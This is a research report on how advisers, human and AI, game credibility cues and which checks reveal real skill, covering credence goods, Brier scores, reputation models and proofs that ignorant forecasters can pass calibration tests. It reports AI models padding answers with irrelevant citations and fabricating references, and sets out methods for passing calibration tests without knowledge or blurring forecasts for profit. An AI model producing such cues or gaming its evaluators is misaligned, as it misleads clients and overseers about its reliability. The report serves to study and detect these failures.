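# How credibility cues are gamed in expert advice, by people and by AI, and which checks reveal skill

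## Why buyers of advice judge by cues

People pay for advice on investments, illnesses, lawsuits and business plans because the adviser knows more than they do. That same gap in knowledge makes it hard for them to judge whether the advice is good, so they rely on credibility cues. These are observable features of an adviser or a message that raise trust, whether or not they correlate with accuracy. In this report, an adviser is any person or AI that gives a forecast or recommendation someone else acts on.

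A client who has sold a flat wants to know whether to put the money into shares now or wait a year, so she sees two advisers. The first tells her that prices will certainly be higher in twelve months. He has a finance degree on the wall, appears on television and gives her a report with sixty footnotes. The second puts the chance of higher prices at 65% and mentions having been wrong about such forecasts fairly often. The client cannot redo either analysis, and waiting to see what happens does not help her much. If prices rise, she learns almost nothing about whom to hire again, because both advisers thought a rise was more likely and a coin toss would have predicted it half the time.

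Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. The term comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes credence goods from older categories, in which buyers already know the quality (petrol), can inspect it before paying (clothes) or learn it through use (wine). After a car repair, the owner can see that the car runs again but not whether a cheaper part would have worked. Audits indicate how far sellers exploit this. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews a Swiss study in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, 50 of whom recommended some. In an Indian study of life insurance agents, as few as 5% of recommendations were suitable.

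Those sellers may well have known better. The standard credence-goods model assumes that the expert diagnoses the problem correctly and that the only doubt is whether he acts on the diagnosis. The model offers two remedies. Under liability, the seller must solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which service she got, so the seller cannot charge her for a more expensive one. Neither does much for the client with the flat money, who worries that an adviser does not know the answer and perhaps does not realize it. Liability would also be an odd rule for forecasts. If an adviser correctly gives events a 70% chance, they will still fail to happen three times in ten, and a money-back guarantee would penalize him for sound work.

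### Costly cues and cheap ones

A cue is informative when it is harder for a bad adviser to produce than for a good one, and this difference matters more than the price itself. Suppose looking competent brings in £50,000 of fees, and a demanding qualification costs a capable candidate £20,000 in time and tuition but an incapable one £80,000, because he keeps failing the exam. Only the capable candidate will pursue it, so a client can treat the certificate as evidence of ability. If a diploma mill sells a passable imitation for £500, anyone can get one, and the certificate is worthless to a client who cannot tell a real one from a fake.

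Confidence is about the easiest cue to produce. An adviser can say "certainly" as easily as "probably", and faces no penalty for it, at least until somebody compares the statement with what happened. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of taking expressed confidence as a sign of competence, and laboratory experiments have measured how far clients follow it. Agreeing with the client is nearly as easy, since the adviser only has to find out what the client already thinks. Fame takes longer to acquire, but a television producer can book the same guest year after year without looking up his old forecasts.

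The value of a credential depends on the body that grants it. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, is more pessimistic than the philosopher Alvin Goldman about several of the cues Goldman suggested to laypeople. Sham institutions issue credentials that experts can recognize as worthless but laypeople mostly can't. Skill in debate may even favor the non-expert, because a flat-Earther can prepare for the handful of standard arguments against him, while the scientist opposite has to answer an unlimited supply of bad ones. Harris argues that unreliable people also put on a good show of open-mindedness and humility, and that real experts often come across as dismissive. This weakens two cues that look more promising, since someone who never admits a mistake is unlikely to correct it. Even a cautious adviser's "I have often been wrong" is weak evidence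 of skill, because anyone can say it.

Readers mostly don't check citations, though being able to check them makes them seem harder to fake. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot, whose answers came with no link, one link or five links. For some participants, the links were taken at random from other people's questions. Answers with links earned more trust than answers without. Ding and colleagues report that this held even for random links, though these earned less trust than relevant ones. Five links earned no more trust than one. Participants hovered over a link to inspect it for only 193 of 1,976 answers. When they did, answers with random links earned no more trust than answers with none.

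Padding an answer with citations seems to work better on lay readers than on researchers who can check the sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied a public site where users vote between two AI answers. It found that preference rose with the number of citations that supported the answer's claims (a coefficient of 0.285) and almost as much with the number of irrelevant ones (0.273), though this is a correlation and the citations may not have caused the votes. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of those comparisons, in which the voters were researchers with access to the sources. Raising an answer's citation count relative to its rival's by one standard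 deviation lowered its chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points.

An adviser can make luck look like skill through selection, which means showing only the successes from a larger set of attempts. Buyers can guard against this by asking for the whole track record, which lists all the adviser's past forecasts and how they turned out.

### Scoring a track record

A track record needs ground truth, the outcome or correct answer against which someone can check the advice. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people estimated the number of dots in an image, between 942 and 3,084, over 16 rounds. An algorithm gave them advice that was much too low because it sampled only the sparse edges of the picture. Explaining how the algorithm worked made participants follow it less but did not improve their guesses. Their guesses improved when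 they saw the right answer after each round. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (2022), found that the explanation made decisions worse.

Suppose the client obtains five old forecasts from each adviser on whether a particular share would beat the market over the next quarter. This happened in two of the five cases. The last two columns are for a forecaster who knows only that overall frequency, called the base rate, and says 40% every time.

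| Question | Outcome | Confident adviser | Squared gap | Cautious adviser | Squared gap | Base rate | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes (1) | 100% | 0.00 | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 2 | no (0) | 100% | 1.00 | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 3 | no (0) | 100% | 1.00 | 40% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 4 | yes (1) | 100% | 0.00 | 70% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 5 | no (0) | 0% | 0.00 | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
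| Average | | | **0.40** | | **0.078** | | **0.24** |

The averages in the bottom row are Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over forecasts, and lower is better. On question 3 the cautious adviser said 40% and the share lagged, so the gap is 0.4 and its square is 0.16. The confident adviser was right three times out of five but still did worse than the forecaster who said 40% throughout, because a forecast made with certainty scores 1.00, the worst possible, when it is wrong.

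The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to "play the system", and under this one a forecaster does best, in expectation, by reporting what she believes. His version adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern figure. Ten real forecasts in his paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

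The score measures two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated adviser's stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The confident adviser was poorly calibrated, since only two of the four events given a 100% chance happened. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The cautious adviser gave an average of 75% to the two events that happened and about 27% to the three that did not. The confident adviser's averages were 100% and 67%.

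The base-rate forecaster gave 40% to both groups, so his forecasts show no discrimination. His calibration is perfect, because 40% of the events he forecast at 40% happened. But he cannot help a client decide which share to buy, because he gives the same number for all of them. An adviser who advertises good calibration has therefore not yet shown that he knows anything about the particular case.

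Statisticians separate the parts by grouping together all forecasts with the same stated probability:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared distance between the stated probability in a group and the frequency in that group. Resolution, which is closely related to discrimination, is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and the forecaster can't influence it. Kolassa works through 64 forecasts in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. Their score is 0.199, with a calibration error of 0.012, resolution of 0.061 and uncertainty of 0.249 (parts rounded). A forecast that always gives the base rate has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty, which in the table is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

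A low score on its own can mislead for the same reason. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather-forecasting specialists, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill. If one firm in a hundred goes bankrupt each year, forecasting a 1% chance of bankruptcy for every firm scores 0.0099, much better than the cautious adviser's 0.078. Because an adviser can get a good score by picking easy questions, the client should compare it with the score from forecasting the base rate on the same questions.

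### How long a record has to be

Five forecasts prove nothing, of course. To see how many would, take the simplest case, in which an adviser makes yes-or-no calls and is right 60% of the time, and the client wants to tell him from someone flipping a coin. She has to choose two error rates. Say she accepts a 5% chance of passing a coin-flipper (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of passing the real thing (80% power). Over n independent calls the coin-flipper's share of correct calls varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), and the skilled adviser's around 0.6 with √(0.24/n). The pass mark must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the first and 0.842 below the second. Solving for n gives

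n = [(1.645 × √0.25 + 0.842 × √0.24) / (0.60 − 0.50)]² = (1.235 / 0.1)² ≈ 153

So the client needs about 153 calls, and the adviser passes if he gets roughly 87 of them right. (This uses the normal approximation; an exact binomial calculation gives just under 160 calls.) At one call a month, the record takes nearly thirteen years to build. A smaller edge takes many more calls to detect. *Are You Good or Just Up?*, a newsletter essay, applies the same two standards to a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, and the formula gives about 620 flips.

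Advisers without skill can also pass by luck. If ten advisers in a hundred are skilled enough to be right 60% of the time and the other ninety flip coins, about eight of the skilled advisers and four or five of the coin-flippers will pass. More than a third of those who pass would then have no skill.

Forecasting researchers often quote a lower figure, around 100 questions, for separating accurate forecasters from lucky ones. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, gives a number of that order of magnitude. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise tournament designers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, pose 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. The figure can be lower because probabilities contain more information than yes-or-no calls, and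 because picking a promising group out of thousands is easier than proving that one named person beats another. One hundred questions may be too few to prove that. In simulations from *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, 100 questions showed a significant difference less than half the time, even when the gap in skill was fairly large.

All of this assumes that calls are independent, and real ones seldom are. An adviser who says in January that ten technology shares will rise has made something closer to one call than ten. If calls come in batches of m, and any two in a batch have a correlation of ρ in whether they turn out right, the client needs roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, and 153 calls become about 430. If one common cause runs through the entire record, N calls provide only as much evidence as N / (1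 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of only 0.05 the ceiling is 20, far short of 153, however many more calls of the same kind the adviser makes. An adviser who predicted rising prices throughout a ten-year boom is close to this case.

### Advice from AI

A client who asks an AI model instead meets the same difficulty. She can see the price, the speed and the prose, but often can't judge reliability even after use, which is why *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) models such services as credence goods. Polished writing used to take some knowledge, or at least some effort, but a model produces it as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, stresses that such prose reads as trustworthy either way, and cites a check that found 44.5% of the references were fabricated in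 research proposals a leading model drafted without grounding in the literature. General wariness does not solve the problem. In the laboratory markets of Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, buyers without liability protection were mostly less willing to approach language models than human sellers, and the markets generally became less efficient. Building a track record is faster for a model, which can answer 150 test questions in minutes. But this works only where somebody already has the answers, and a model that misunderstands a topic may get a whole batch wrong together. No single kind of evidence covers all these issues. Economic theory can show what advisers gain by looking able and which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass. Laboratory experiments, on human advisers and on AI, can measure trust against answers the experimenter knows, while market data and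 consultants' own accounts show what happens when feedback is slow or missing. Forecasting tournaments supply the long scored records that most clients never see, and training experiments show what a model learns when it is rewarded for a rater's approval.

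## Economic models of advisers who want to look able

Economists have also studied advisers who, unlike the sellers in credence-goods models, gain nothing from recommending one option over another and only want clients to think them able. In several well-known models, this motive makes their advice worse, even though clients reason perfectly and can compare what an adviser said with what happened.

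### Hiding an unlikely finding

A client wants to know whether a regulator will approve a merger. Before any advice is given, everyone shares the same prior probabilities: 0.8 for approval (state A) and 0.2 for refusal (state B). An adviser's private research then gives her a signal pointing to A or B. Half of all advisers are able, and their signals are always right. The other half get signals that are right half the time, like a coin toss. Nobody, including the adviser, knows which kind she is. After she gives her advice, the regulator announces its decision and clients revise the probability that she is able. She cares only about this probability, which is her reputation.

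Suppose her signal points to B. Signals are right 75% of the time on average, so the probability that the state is B and the signal is right is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the probability that the state is A and the signal is wrong is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Given her signal, the probability of B is therefore 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43. If she reports B and clients assume she is reporting her signal honestly, her reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 if she is right. It falls to zero if she is wrong, because able advisers never err.

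| She says | Chance of being right | Reputation if right | Reputation if wrong | Expected reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (the truth) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0 | **0.29** |
| A | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0 | **0.38** |

So she says A. An adviser whose signal points to A also says A, because she is 92% sure of it. Clients who understand this learn nothing about the merger or the adviser from hearing "A". Honest reports would have moved the probability of approval to 92% or 57%, but it stays at 80%. The loss grows with the number of advisers. If two of them had independently seen B, honest reports would have raised the probability of refusal to 69% and reversed the client's decision, but both say A.

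Clients who keep taking advice at face value do no better, and they also reward the wrong advisers. An adviser who does no research and always says A is right in 80% of such cases and ends up with an average reputation of 0.53, while one who reports her signal faithfully is right in 75% and ends up with 0.50.

This example is the simplest case in *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006). ("Cheap talk" is the economists' term for statements a speaker can make without giving anything up.) In this case, advisers report their signals honestly only if the prior lies between (1 − E)/2 and (1 + E)/2, where E is the average chance that an adviser's signal is informative rather than noise. Here E is 0.5, so the range runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Within that range, an adviser's signal makes the state it points to the likelier one, so reporting it gives her the best chance of being right.

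The result is harsher when signals come in degrees, as most real ones do. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is then impossible outside some special cases, such as when nobody has any prior idea of the answer. If clients expected the plain truth, an adviser could usually gain by shading her report a little. In their main examples, she would shade it towards what people already expected, because extreme readings look like noise. Clients allow for the shading, so it does not fool them, but the advice becomes less precise. In one version of the model, the adviser can credibly tell clients only whether her reading was above or below the expected figure. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) quotes an encyclopaedia entry on economics that describes much the same pattern, with predictions doing better on direction than on magnitude.

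Hiring more advisers does not restore honesty. If their signals are independent given the true state, each adviser behaves as she would alone, even if she cares about her standing relative to the others. The proof does not cover contests that reward only the adviser with the best reputation. Paying advisers according to what they report could restore honesty, but this requires a contract, which could be based on a scoring rule.

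### Following the first speaker

The problem gets worse when advisers speak in turn. Suppose the same advisers start with a prior of 0.6 for A, which is inside the honest range. The first adviser sees A and reports it, which raises the probability of A to 0.82. The second sees B, which brings the probability back down to 0.6. A is still the better bet for her reputation, so she says A. The third adviser knows that the second would have said A whatever she saw, so the third also starts from 0.82 and says A whatever she sees, as does every later adviser. If fifty advisers agree in this way, the client has only the first adviser's evidence, and there is an 18% chance that all fifty are wrong.

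Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, introduced this idea for company managers who copy each other's investments and ignore their own substantive information. The managers are smart or dumb without knowing which, and the labor market judges them by their choices and the results. Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required smart managers to make some of the same mistakes. Agreement then looks like a sign of intelligence, and a manager who fails alongside others may only have shared a smart colleague's bad luck. In a comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this condition was necessary only because the original model assumed a very particular prior probability that an investment is good. If signals are equally accurate for good and bad investments, that prior is exactly one half. At any other prior, independent signals can also produce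 herding, as in the example above, and herding is certain to start in a long enough line of advisers.

### Bold at first, stubborn later

Models in which advisers know how able they are can explain why some, such as television pundits, depart from the consensus. An adviser who knows that she is able can risk reporting an unlikely signal. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version, weaker advisers with the same signal sometimes report it and sometimes give the expected answer instead. Disagreeing with everyone then becomes a credibility cue, but a noisy one, because some dissenters are weak. If clients expect advisers to state their overall estimate, these advisers want to exaggerate how far it is from the prior, because people with good information move further from the prior.

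Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. The market sees his decisions but not the outcome, so it has to judge his ability by those decisions. At first he exaggerates his own information. Later he becomes too conservative and won't change course in response to new information.

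A small calculation shows why both habits look good. Suppose people's uncertainty about next year's growth has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An able forecaster gets readings with a typical error of 0.5 points, and a weak one gets readings with a typical error of 1.4. If both are honest, the able forecaster's first reading moves her estimate by about 0.9 points and the weak one's by about 0.6. After a second reading the order reverses. The able forecaster revises by about 0.3 points, because she was already close, and the weak one by about 0.4. A big first move and a small second one are therefore both signs of good information, and a forecaster who cares about her reputation will fake them. (If able people's information improved much faster than everyone else's, changing one's mind could look clever instead.)

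### Advice that sounds biased

In the models so far, clients doubt only the adviser's ability. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) lets them doubt her motives. A client decides how much of a risky asset to buy. The adviser gets a signal about whether it will do well, and the signal is right with probability 0.75. A good adviser wants what the client wants. A biased one always wants the client to buy more, perhaps because her firm has stock to sell. The client sees how the asset performs and then asks her for advice on a second decision.

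In the second round, advisers have no reason to protect their reputations, so the good adviser is honest and the biased one says "buy". The client gives more weight to "buy" the more he trusts the adviser, so both kinds want to be trusted. In the first round, biased advisers say "buy" more often than good ones do, so saying it lowers an adviser's reputation even if she is right. If the client starts out thinking that good and biased advisers are equally likely, and biased advisers always say "buy", a correct "buy" lowers the probability that she is good from 50% to 43%, and an incorrect one lowers it to 20%. "Don't buy" raises it to 100%, whether or not it is correct.

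An honest adviser who thinks the asset is good must therefore choose between helping the client now and being believed next time. If the second decision matters enough, the first round of advice conveys no information, even when she wants a good reputation only so that her later advice will be useful. In Morris's model, concern for reputation also has benefits, because it makes biased advisers tone down their advice and helps clients identify them. When the first decision is the more important one, honest advice survives and clients benefit overall.

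The distortion depends largely on everyone knowing which way a bad adviser leans. In this two-signal setting, advisers can still be honest if some bad advisers lean towards buying and others equally towards selling, or if an adviser can prove afterwards what she saw. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) describes circumstances in which unbiased experts take the suspect position to protect their reputations, so even the direction of the distortion depends on the circumstances.

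In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), the same fear closes a market. A long series of motorists each decide whether to take a car to the same mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. For example, the right repair might be worth £100 to the motorist, and the wrong one might cost her £200. A good mechanic cares about these sums as if they were his own, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists can see the mechanic's past repairs but never learn whether they were necessary.

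*Reputation in Markets*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), explains how hiring breaks down. After enough engine replacements in a row, say 100, no motorist will hire the mechanic. Suppose a good mechanic has done 99 and the next car really needs an engine. If he replaces it, he gains £100 and never works again. If he does a useless tune-up, he loses £200 but proves he is not the bad type, so he can earn £100 from every later customer. He does better with the tune-up if he values each future customer at more than 75% of the one before. The motorist can work this out too, so she doesn't hire him after 99 engines. The same reasoning then applies after 98, then 97, and so on back to the first customer. A patient mechanic therefore never gets any work, even if almost all mechanics are good.

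Garages do stay in business, so some assumption must fail in practice. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) trace the result to two conditions. Clients are free to stay away, and anything the expert does that would attract them might also be taken as a sign that he is bad. Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided when clients also have long-run interests, as the owner of a taxi fleet would. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) suggests a different problem. It reports that consumers in California were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emission inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. The strong incentive that reputation gave these inspectors was therefore partly an incentive to please customers.

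### Clients who rely on anecdotes

The models above assume that clients are excellent statisticians. *The Market for Quacks* (Spiegler, 2006) studies a market where they are not. Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, presents it as one of three parables about people who value worthless actions because they draw false causal inferences from data. In a simple example, half of all patients recover from an illness whatever they do. Each patient hears one story about each quack and one about somebody who did nothing, and she expects the same to happen to her. With two quacks in town, 37.5% of patients hear that doing nothing failed and that at least one quack succeeded, so they are willing to pay. With ten quacks, almost 50% are. Competition brings in more customers for a useless service, and it does not push the price to zero, because some patients have heard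 a success story about only one quack. Szech (2011), in *Becoming a bad doctor*, extends the model to doctors of differing quality and finds that all of them, however bad, make a profit.

A sham expert can also keep a reputation among clients who reason well and can see the whole track record. Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, draws on the oracle at Delphi, whose priests heard news from influential visitors. In his example, each client holds a piece of information that is useful only in combination with the previous client's. An expert with no knowledge of her own can advise correctly three times in four by remembering what the previous client told her. If a genuine seer would do no better, clients cannot tell the two apart by their records, however long. Clients still get good advice from the sham expert, at least as long as others keep coming.

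### When reputation keeps advisers honest

The more optimistic models are mostly about effort. In Holmstrom's (1999) model, a manager's results depend on ability, effort and luck, and the market pays him according to the ability it infers, so he works hard to raise that estimate. Wolitzky's version gives the size of this incentive. If one result is as informative as everything the market knew beforehand, the first result moves the estimate by half of the surprise (the gap between the actual and expected result), and the tenth moves it by only one eleventh. If results contain nine times as much noise, measured by variance, even the first moves it by only a tenth. Effort therefore falls as the market becomes more certain of the manager's ability, unless that ability keeps changing. Holmstrom adds that discounting and risk aversion limit how well the market can discipline managers.

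Reputation disciplines an adviser best when outcomes arrive often and quickly, everyone can see them, and she cares about her future income. Public outcomes would solve the mechanic's problem. If motorists learned which repair each car had needed, replacing an engine that was really worn out would no longer count against him. But quick, public outcomes are not enough when the problem is candor. The merger adviser's client learns the answer immediately, and she still hides what she found. Caring about future income helps when good outcomes build the reputation. It can do harm when clients judge the recommendation by how it sounds, as with the patient mechanic who does the useless tune-up.

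None of these models can show how common such behavior is. They assume that clients know the share of able advisers, the adviser's motives and how likely each outcome was before the advice, all of which real clients have to guess. Several also allow an outcome in which clients ignore all advice and advisers say nothing useful. Because small changes in the assumptions switch the prediction from caution to exaggeration, some model will fit almost any forecast after the fact. Field data on pundits and analysts can narrow the choice of models, but Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a direct test requires the adviser's private information, which researchers rarely have.

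In a laboratory, researchers know what private signal each adviser received because they hand out the signals themselves. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had participants report on an uncertain state to evaluators, who then checked the report against the truth. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. Two other patterns did not fit the standard theory.

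## Proofs that an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

Clients can check an adviser's track record for calibration even when the adviser hides or shades what she knows, but an adviser who knows nothing can pass this check too. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the outcomes. The paper was published seven years after the technical report. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls many journal rejections on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

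If it rains every other day, an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated by repeating the base rate of 50%. Surprisingly, she can also be calibrated on a sequence that an opponent picks to make her fail.

### The game against the rainmaker

In the proof, that opponent is a "rainmaker" who decides each day whether it will rain, while the forecaster announces a probability. Both know all the earlier weather and forecasts, but neither sees the other's choice for that day. The forecaster's calibration error, computed at the end, is the average gap between each probability she announced and how often it rained when she announced it. She tries to keep this error small while he tries to make it large.

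An ignorant forecaster has to randomize to be sure of passing. If she follows a fixed rule, an adversary who controls the weather can work out each day's forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. It then always rains after a forecast of 30% and never after one of 70%, and every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. If she draws her forecast at random, he can't know in advance which number to discredit.

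Hart's proof that randomizing is enough has three steps.

1. Make the game finite. Let the forecaster use only ten numbers (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) and stop after 1,000 days.
2. Suppose the rainmaker has to reveal his strategy first, including the odds of any dice he rolls. She can then calculate each day's chance of rain and announce the nearest permitted number, which is at most 5 points off. If she uses each number about 100 times, luck moves the frequency of rain by another 5 points or less on average. Her expected calibration error is therefore at most 10 points.
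3. Apply von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a finite game where both sides may randomize, a player who can secure a result by replying to each known strategy can also secure it with one strategy chosen in advance. The forecaster therefore has a single randomized strategy that keeps her expected error to 10 points against every rainmaker.

That strategy works against all weather, so she can use it without knowing anything about the weather. Step 3 is valid here only because the game is finite and the players can randomize. Hart compares it to the fallacy of inferring from "every child has a mother" that all children have the same mother.

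N³ days of forecasts are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/N. An expected error of 5 percentage points (N = 20) therefore needs at most 8,000 days, or about 22 years of daily forecasts.

The minimax argument proves that a strategy exists without identifying it, but later work supplies explicit methods. Hart considers the one in Foster and Hart's *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) the simplest. Such a method requires only a tally of whether rain has followed each forecast number too often or too rarely. The forecaster finds two adjacent numbers, say 45% and 55%, where rain has been too frequent after the lower and too rare after the higher, and picks one at random. Rain then worsens the tally if she picked 45% and improves it if she picked 55%, while a dry day does the reverse. With the right odds for the pick, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel in either case.

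### Other tests fall the same way

Adding more checks, for instance on even-numbered days or on days after rain, doesn't help the client. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), describes a scheme that eventually passes every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, generalized the result beyond calibration tests. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of periods and passes a truthful expert with a probability of, say, 95%, whatever process generates the data. A forecaster who knows nothing can then pass it with a probability of 95% on every possible sequence, which makes the test "manipulable". The proof uses the same game between the forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster knew Nature's process, she could report the true probabilities and pass 95% of the time, so a version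 of the minimax theorem implies that she has a single strategy that does as well against every process.

Keeping the choice of test secret is little help, because a forecaster who knows which tests the client might use, and the odds of each, can treat the random choice among them as a single test. Collecting more data is also little help. Shmaya proved in 2008 that, under a mild technical condition, an ignorant forecaster can manipulate any test that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes, even if the record is endless.

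### How an informed adviser can blur her forecasts

An adviser who does know something can exploit a calibration test for profit. Suppose she honestly puts the chance of success at 0.2 for half of the investments and 0.6 for the other half. Success earns the client £60 and failure costs him £40, so he buys whenever she says 0.4 or more. She earns a commission on each sale. If she reports 0.4 every time, she passes the test because 40% of the investments succeed, and he buys all of them instead of half.

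| | Honest forecasts | 0.4 every time |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Client buys | 50% of the time | 100% of the time |
| Client's average gain per investment offered | £10 | £0 |

In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2026, first presented in 2024), Jain and Perchet work out how far an adviser can distort her forecasts and still pass a calibration test. In their model, the client trusts the forecasts as long as they pass, and the adviser is heavily penalized if they fail. In the long run, she can average her honest forecasts together in any way she likes, but she cannot spread them further apart. If the honest chances of rain are 80% and 20%, she can pass by forecasting a suitable mixture of 60% and 40%, but she would fail by forecasting 100% and 0%.

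An informed adviser still has an advantage in this model, though partly at the client's expense. In the example above, an ignorant adviser who knew only the base rate could also say 0.4 every time and sell as much as the informed one. But if the client bought only at 0.5 or above, the ignorant adviser would sell nothing. The informed adviser could say 0.5 for all the good investments and a third of the poor ones. Those forecasts would be calibrated, and they would produce a sale two thirds of the time, compared with half the time under honest reporting. Advisers may also blur forecasts for reasons other than commissions. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that knows the chances are 5% or 95% but reports 15% or 85%, because vaguer forecasts keep users on the site for longer.

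### Ways out, and what each costs

Sandroni's theorem has conditions, and economists have escaped it by dropping one or another of them.

Before any data arrive, the client can ask the adviser for a complete theory, which states what she would forecast after every possible history, including those that never happen. *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg 2005) proves that a test of such theories can pass a true theory and still resist manipulation. The proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that standard mathematics can neither prove nor refute. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni 2009) gets the result without that assumption. Roughly, its test picks out a collection of sequences to which the adviser's theory assigns almost no probability, and rejects the theory if one of them occurs. The collections for different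 theories overlap enough that, however an ignorant adviser randomizes, some sequences are certain to expose her.

Writing out a theory is laborious, because one that covers twenty yes-or-no outcomes needs more than a million probabilities. The guarantee is also weak, because the sequences of outcomes that would expose an ignorant forecaster exist and are numerous in a topological sense, but need not be likely. Olszewski and Sandroni say they do not claim that an uninformed expert is likely to fail.

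**Comparing experts.** *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes cross-calibration, which checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. On days when one expert puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40% and the other at 30%, the actual frequency of rises cannot match both forecasts. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run, and an ignorant rival tested alongside that expert fails unless the true process belongs to a topologically small set. If both experts are ignorant, a stricter version of the test prevents them from both passing, except on a small set of outcomes, but it also fails some experts who know the true probabilities. Cross-calibration also needs much more data. If each expert has ten possible forecasts, there are a hundred combinations, and observing each one for a hundred days would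 take 10,000 days.

Another approach is to check which expert gave the higher probability to what happened. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, show that a test of this kind can avoid ever naming the wrong expert only if it is sometimes inconclusive. They also describe Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result that, if one of two experts is informed, such a comparison either identifies her or the other expert's forecasts were close to hers. In the second case, the client has lost little by following the wrong expert.

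**Limiting the theories allowed.** If everyone knows that the data come from a coin with a fixed bias, the client can require the adviser to forecast the same number every day and compare it with the long-run frequency. An ignorant adviser can only guess that number. But an honest adviser fails if the client's assumption is wrong. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, let the adviser be unsure of the bias and revise her forecasts as she learns. They show that a nonmanipulable test then exists for an infinite record, but not for any finite record, however long.

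Suppose a client tries to attract only informed advisers by offering £1,000 and charging a £10,000 penalty for failing a test that truthful advisers pass 95% of the time. A truthful adviser expects to earn £500. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant adviser can expect to earn £500 too, so both accept the contract.

A client with two advisers can do better. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) propose paying each adviser according to how far her Brier score beats her rival's, plus a small bonus. Suppose the rate is £10,000 per point of Brier score and the bonus is £100. An adviser who knows the true probability expects to receive at least the bonus. If an adviser thinks the probability could be either 0.2 or 0.6, her best forecast for the worst case is 0.4, and she expects to lose £300 if her rival knows the truth. The scheme works with a single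 event, but it deters only ignorant advisers who judge a contract by its worst case, and two ignorant advisers who give the same forecast both collect the bonus.

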